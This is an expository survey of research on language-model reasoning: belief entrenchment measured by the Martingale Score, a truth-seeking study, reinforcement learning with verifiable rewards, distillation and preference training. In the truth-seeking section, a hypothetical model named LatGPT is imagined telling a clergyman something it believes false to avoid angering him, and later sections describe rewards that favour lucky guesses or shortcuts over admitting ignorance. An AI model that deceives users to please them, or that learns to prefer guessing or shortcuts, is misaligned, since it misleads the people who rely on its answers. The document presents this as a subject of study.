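Giving the same answer with and without reasoning is not a reliable sign of unfaithfulness either. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models' answers stayed the same mostly when their initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

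### Why changes of mind should be unpredictable

Even if the written steps decide the answer, the model may use them only to justify its initial belief. A single chain of reasoning cannot show whether this happened, because the evidence sometimes supports that belief. But a tendency to reason this way can show up across many questions.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and is about to read a report. She expects a 60% chance of good news, which would raise her estimate to 90%, and a 40% chance of bad news, which would lower it to 40%. Her average estimate after reading is

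0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

which is what she believes already. If she expected to end up at 80% on average, she should believe 80% now. This is the martingale property. If *b* is a belief before reasoning and Δ*b* is the change in it, then for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0, for every starting belief *p*

A reasoner with belief entrenchment breaks this rule by tending to move further in the direction it already leaned. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure the tendency by fitting a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief. The slope of the line is the score:

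*M* = Σ (Δ*b*ᵢ − mean Δ*b*) × (*b*ᵢ − mean *b*) / Σ (*b*ᵢ − mean *b*)²

where *i* runs over the questions. The calculation does not need the correct answers. This invented example compares two reasoners that start with the same beliefs about four questions:

| Starting belief | Reasoner A, final belief | Reasoner A, change | Reasoner B, final belief | Reasoner B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
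| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is zero for both. For reasoner A,

*M* = (0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.07 / 0.20 = 0.35

For reasoner B, the terms in the numerator cancel, so *M* is 0. Reasoner A became more certain of whatever it already favoured, while B's changes had no such trend. A real test needs far more than four questions.

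A score of zero does not prove that a reasoner is rational. One that raised every belief by 10 points would have a slope of zero, even though its changes would be completely predictable. A positive score can also come from a model whose first estimates are too cautious, in which case moving further in the same direction makes them more accurate. The score therefore has to be checked against real outcomes.

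### Belief entrenchment in language models

He and colleagues calculated the score for six models in three domains:

- **Forecasting.** The models estimated the chances of future events, using questions from Metaculus and Polymarket.
- **Questions of value.** They considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments.
- **Academic review.** They decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

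GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step from 0 to 1. These ratings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72. The table shows the scores per step of reasoning, without special instructions. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Forecasting | Questions of value | Academic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067* | 0.073* |
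| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.050* | 0.068* |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | 0.116* | 0.103* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | 0.121* | 0.101* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.142* | 0.089* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.104* | 0.082* |

Small scores can add up over a chain. If the score stayed at 0.05 for each step and the average did not change, a belief that started 10 points above the average would be about 16 points above it after ten steps.

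The researchers also told the models either to think critically or to stick to their initial view. Across all instructions, 51 of the 54 scores for chains of thought were positive. Asking a model to think critically did little to stop entrenchment: the average score across all setups was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with the instruction to stick to the initial view. Debate between two copies of a model looked more promising in forecasting, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but many debate scores in academic review were clearly positive.

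To test whether entrenchment goes with worse answers, the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In forecasting with chains of thought, setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The comparison between setups supports a link but does not prove that entrenchment is the cause, since a model that forecasts badly for other reasons might also be more entrenched.

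The team did not demonstrate the link in academic review, where acceptance decisions are a noisy standard of truth. Questions of value had no correct answer to compare with. The models included DeepSeek R1, but the team says it did not systematically study reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. The results are therefore good evidence of entrenchment in ordinary chains of thought, but weaker evidence about current reasoning models.

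### A model trained on church texts

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, part of the series *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI* from an Anthropic research fellowship, uses an imaginary model to separate honesty from truth-seeking. The year is 1543, and LatGPT has learned from a vast amount of church text. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun. The model might respond in three ways:

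- **Dishonestly.** It reasons that Copernicus is probably right but that the user, a clergyman, would be angry to hear it, and answers that he is wrong.
- **Honestly, without seeking the truth.** It reasons that Copernicus contradicts the Pope, believes for that reason that he is wrong, and says so.
- **Honestly, while seeking the truth.** It reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope and that Copernicus explains them better. It answers that he might be right, depending on whether his theory predicts future observations.

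Truth-seeking here means a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it learned in training. LatGPT can do this only if it has also learned what astronomers observed and why observations deserve more trust than authority. If its training text contained only official doctrine, the same reasoning method could lead it back to the Pope's answer.

The study breaks the lack of truth-seeking into seven failures and tries to measure each:

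| Failure | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion, putting acceptability before accuracy, or repeating common wisdom | Ratings by a judge based on debate between models | Correlation of 0.595 with human ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Martingale Score | Higher scores went with worse forecasts |
| Giving in to the user while reasoning | Whether the model mentions opposing considerations after the user supports a false answer that is easier to justify | Models mentioned them less often |
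| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers | Strong correlation with ratings on LMArena, a site where users compare models |
| Vague claims that nobody can test | How much an answer helps another model predict information from outside sources | The measure failed |

The correlation of 0.595 is respectable, since two panels of human reviewers at a 2021 machine-learning conference agreed about as well. The evidence for the consistency measure is weaker because LMArena ratings reflect which answers users prefer. A set of beliefs can also be consistent but false, as LatGPT's might be.

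In about half of the tests, training a model to do better on one measure made no difference to its performance on another or made it worse. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. Only changing the model's standing instructions reliably improved results across measures. Even so, accuracy in forecasting did not correlate with accuracy in academic review across different sets of instructions. The study concludes that truth-seeking is several separate abilities rather than a single skill.

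One training method rewarded models for mentioning considerations from human-written answers, whatever conclusion the models reached. The models improved greatly on other subjects and measures, mainly because they learned to use much longer reasoning. They became better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at judging them.

Training models directly on forecasts, with the Brier score as the reward, made them better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Training them to imitate example forecasts helped less and made their calibration worse. The reward for good forecasts also made models somewhat less likely to favor acceptable answers over accurate ones. Combining a reward for considerations with the reward for forecasts, in that order, worked poorly.

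The researchers describe the study as preliminary and its results as not conclusive. Its debate judge might stop agreeing with people if developers trained models to get favorable verdicts from it. The researchers also did not look inside the models, so they could not rule out that a model had considered an objection without writing it down.

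## Training that rewards correct answers

Developers can also train a model on problems with known answers, adjusting its weights according to whether it solves them. The model can learn about truth from this feedback, as well as from the statistics of its training text and the reasoning in its prompt. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced most of the reasoning models discussed so far.

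### From the answer key to the weights

For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes several chains of thought, choosing its words partly at random, and ends each with an answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.
3. The training program calculates how far each chain's reward lies above or below the group's average.
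4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average chains more probable and the others less probable.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for GRPO, a widely used version of the method. The size and direction of the push on chain *i* depend on its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

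If two chains out of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful chain has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem once in ten attempts on average, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one success, compared with under 1% when it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts.

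Training that rewards correct answers gives the model information about truth, because a program checks the model's answers against ones that somebody has established. The pretraining loss only compares the model's prediction with whatever the writer put next, true or false. The data-processing inequality limits what step-by-step reasoning can draw from a given set of weights, but it doesn't rule out this gain, because training uses the answer key to change the weights.

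Rewarding correct answers could lead a model to prefer a correct rule over a false one when prediction alone does not. Krestnikov's models, trained on a balanced corpus, had no preference between correct mathematics and a false rule that the text applied consistently. If such a model used each rule in half of its chains, and the false rule always led to a wrong answer, every correct chain would have an advantage of 1 and every false one −1. Krestnikov did not train his models this way, but the calculation suggests that a modest number of checked answers could be enough to create a preference for the correct rule.

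The reward provides at most one bit of information about a chain of reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. Its accuracy also depends on the answer key. If the key attributed summer to the Earth's distance from the Sun, training would make the model more likely to repeat that myth.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format, but did not grade its reasoning. Reasoning that reached the right answer by luck therefore received the same reward as sound reasoning.

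Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that such a reward can still favour sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of chains with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and *β* the same chance for a flawed chain. In a large group, the average advantages are

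sound chains: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

flawed chains: −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of the chains are sound, and sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%, the averages are 0.97 and −0.24. Training then makes sound chains more common, although nobody has read any of them.

The proof assumes that *α* is larger than *β*. This is plausible in arithmetic, where a faulty calculation rarely produces the right number, but a flawed chain can reach the right yes-or-no answer by chance half the time. If the training problems share a shortcut that works more often than the model's attempts to solve them properly, *β* exceeds *α* and the reward favours the shortcut. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reduced this problem by also rewarding correct intermediate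 steps. They could check these steps because they had generated the problems and knew the full solutions.

### Where the reasoning skill comes from

A reward cannot strengthen a chain of reasoning that the model never writes, so some of the skill has to come from earlier training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced answers to the pretraining documents that had made them more likely. They asked two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

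The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. That is far too expensive, so the team estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence ≈ ∇loss(answer) · *H*⁻¹ ∇loss(document)

Each ∇ is again a gradient. The matrix *H* describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for this. A document scores high if learning it would also have made the answer more probable. The team ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for every question. To check the method, they removed the most influential examples from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed examples at random.

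They then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the search also counted separate documents that together contained all the steps. The answers to many steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents ranked low.

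The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or program for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as expected by chance.

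This is good evidence that models learn procedures from text and apply them to new numbers. It supports the optimists' view that prediction teaches more than a list of answers, and it explains why the reasoning skill depends on the corpus. Ruis and colleagues note that they examined only a sample of the pretraining text, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, since relevant procedures ranked high while answers in the sample did not. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also supports the importance of procedures, by showing that early training on abstract, structured data improves later learning from language, code and mathematics.

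### Whether the reward adds new abilities

If pretraining supplies the procedures, reinforcement learning might only make a model use them more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures how many it can solve at all.

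The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during training. The competition problems come from the same collection as the training problems, but the model had not trained on them.

| Training steps | Competition problems, pass@1 | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
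| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training almost tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy on the competition problems, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer than the base model. On 30 problems from AIME, an American school competition, a trained model solved 19 and its base model solved 23, including the same 19. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use reasoning the base model can already produce, and narrows the range of that reasoning.

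One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach a right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful chains for the hardest school problems it solved, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems. Wen and colleagues checked reasoning on a larger scale, using another model to judge chains from a trained 32-billion-parameter model and its base. When they counted only attempts with both a right answer and sound reasoning, the trained model did better than the base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Lucky guesses seem to explain some of the base model's lead, at least on hard problems, although this depends on how well the judge recognises sound reasoning.

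A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of the gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But a second experiment also suggests that training can add new successes. When the team trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, penalising the failed chains, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. Ordinary training works mostly on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and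 twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the problems. They pretrained small models on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Later reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, which the models could already solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems just beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. The base model also needed some exposure to a subject in pretraining. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to another kind of story problem when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

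The results of experiments on combining skills also depend on the model's starting point. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately and then learned, through rewards, to apply one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no such improvement unless earlier training had included some examples of combined problems. Qu found that models able to carry out every separate step could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) likewise found, in an artificial world, that the outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success.

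Worked solutions from a stronger model can supply correct answers that a model doesn't reach on its own. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When they added such solutions for about 20 carefully chosen problems in each of three rounds, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models. Some of the new ability came from the stronger model, so the result isn't evidence that rewards alone can produce such a gain.

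Much of the accuracy gain from this training can come from changing a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. The base model evidently had most of the necessary skill, although each substitution also changed the text it wrote next.

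Saying that a base model already "can" solve a problem means little in practice if it finds the solution once in a billion attempts. Most of these experiments also used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and fairly short training. *KARL* (2026) trained a larger model to carry out tasks as an agent, and the trained model's best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in sixteen. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that prolonged training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others. Yue's result is therefore strong evidence about a common training method on familiar problems, but it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

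### Rewards and admitting ignorance

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else treats "I don't know" as a mistake. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at an obscure factual question, guessing right once, guessing wrong three times and declining four times. The table compares the advantages under this reward with those under one that deducts a point for a wrong answer:

| Response | Advantage, no deduction | Advantage, one-point deduction |
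|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −1.13 |

Without the deduction for wrong answers, training discourages declining and wrong guesses equally, and strongly encourages a lucky guess. Ordinary test scoring gives developers the same incentive to favor guessing, and this training builds it into the model's weights. With the deduction, the model becomes more likely to decline. If it had answered correctly six times and declined twice, either reward would have made it less likely to decline, as it should.

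Studies of finished models have produced conflicting results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two groups that found reasoning models worse than other models at recognising and declining unanswerable questions, and also cites studies that found higher hallucination rates on factual tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about the cause. Yao and colleagues found that training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on examples.

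These findings are compatible with the earlier comparisons in which thinking made the same model somewhat more accurate on trivia, because a model that declines less often can give more correct answers and also make more false statements. The incentive makes some harm to honesty likely, but the harm does not seem inevitable, since the studies disagree about the effects of complete training programmes.

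Developers can reward accurate confidence as well. If a model states a confidence *q* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, a squared penalty costs it on average

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, claiming 60% costs 0.24 and claiming certainty costs 0.40. The forecasting experiments with the Brier score used this principle, and CALIBER and RL-ARC also trained models' stated confidence. None of this gives a model facts it lacks, but it can teach the model which of its answers to doubt.

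### Turning reasoning into direct answers

Distillation means training a model on the output of another model, or on its own earlier output, which can include the whole chain of thought. DeepSeek's developers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that the resulting model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They concluded that distillation had taught the model new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they tested had not.

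A developer can also delete the chain and train the model on only the question and the final answer. Suppose a model works out in writing that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and a program confirms it by multiplying. After training on the question followed directly by "83 and 97", the model can give the factors at once, even if no person has ever written them down. The direct answer depends on the earlier reasoning and check. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on gwern.net lists several works on moving reasoning into a model this way, including *Learning to Internalize CoT Step by Step* by Deng and colleagues (2024).

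Training a model on reasoning chains may improve its quick judgement even if nobody deletes them. Hu, Gu and colleagues describe research by Kang's group in which a model rarely changed its answer after reconsidering it, but training on chains that included this reconsideration made its first answer more accurate.

Training that rewards correct answers complicates every comparison between direct answers and reasoning in current models. Evans expected developers to train models on the results of the models' own reasoning. If they have done so, a correct direct answer doesn't show what a model can learn from predicting human text. When a model does about as well answering directly as it does with reasoning, reasoning may be of little use for the question, or the model may have already learned the results of its reasoning in training.

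Distillation can't move every ability into the weights. Tracking 128 rotations takes more sequential steps than a small transformer can perform in one pass, so no amount of training on final answers would let it handle every new case directly. Distillation also copies mistakes. If the developer keeps the answers that most chains agree on, without an outside check, the new model learns the misconceptions those chains share and repeats them as confident direct answers.

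### Questions that no program can check

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. The method can also be used on short factual questions if someone has compiled the answers, but learning one stranger's birthday will not help a model work out another's. For a historical interpretation, medical advice or a long report, there may be no single correct answer to check the model's response against.

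Developers often use human ratings for such tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the usual procedure, in which people choose between responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A standard formula for this reward model is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

If 70% of raters preferred the false explanation that the Earth's changing distance from the Sun causes the seasons, the reward model would learn to score it 0.85 points above the correct explanation. Training would then push the language model towards the false explanation, even if it had learned the correct one well during pretraining.

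Raters reward true answers when they know the answer or look it up. When they can't tell which answer is true, they have to rely on other qualities, such as clarity, detail, a confident tone or agreement with their own opinion. Suppose raters recognise the true answer to 60% of questions and choose the more confident answer to the rest. Admitting doubt would then lower a model's ratings on the remaining 40% without raising them on the 60%. This may partly explain why preference training left Mistral 7B overconfident in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues.

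*Escaping the Verifier* proposes training on expert demonstrations instead. This needs no checker, but the model again depends on whether the people who wrote the text were right. Habits learned on checkable problems might also carry over to other subjects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities. It also cites evidence that the reasoning such training produces helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can verify.
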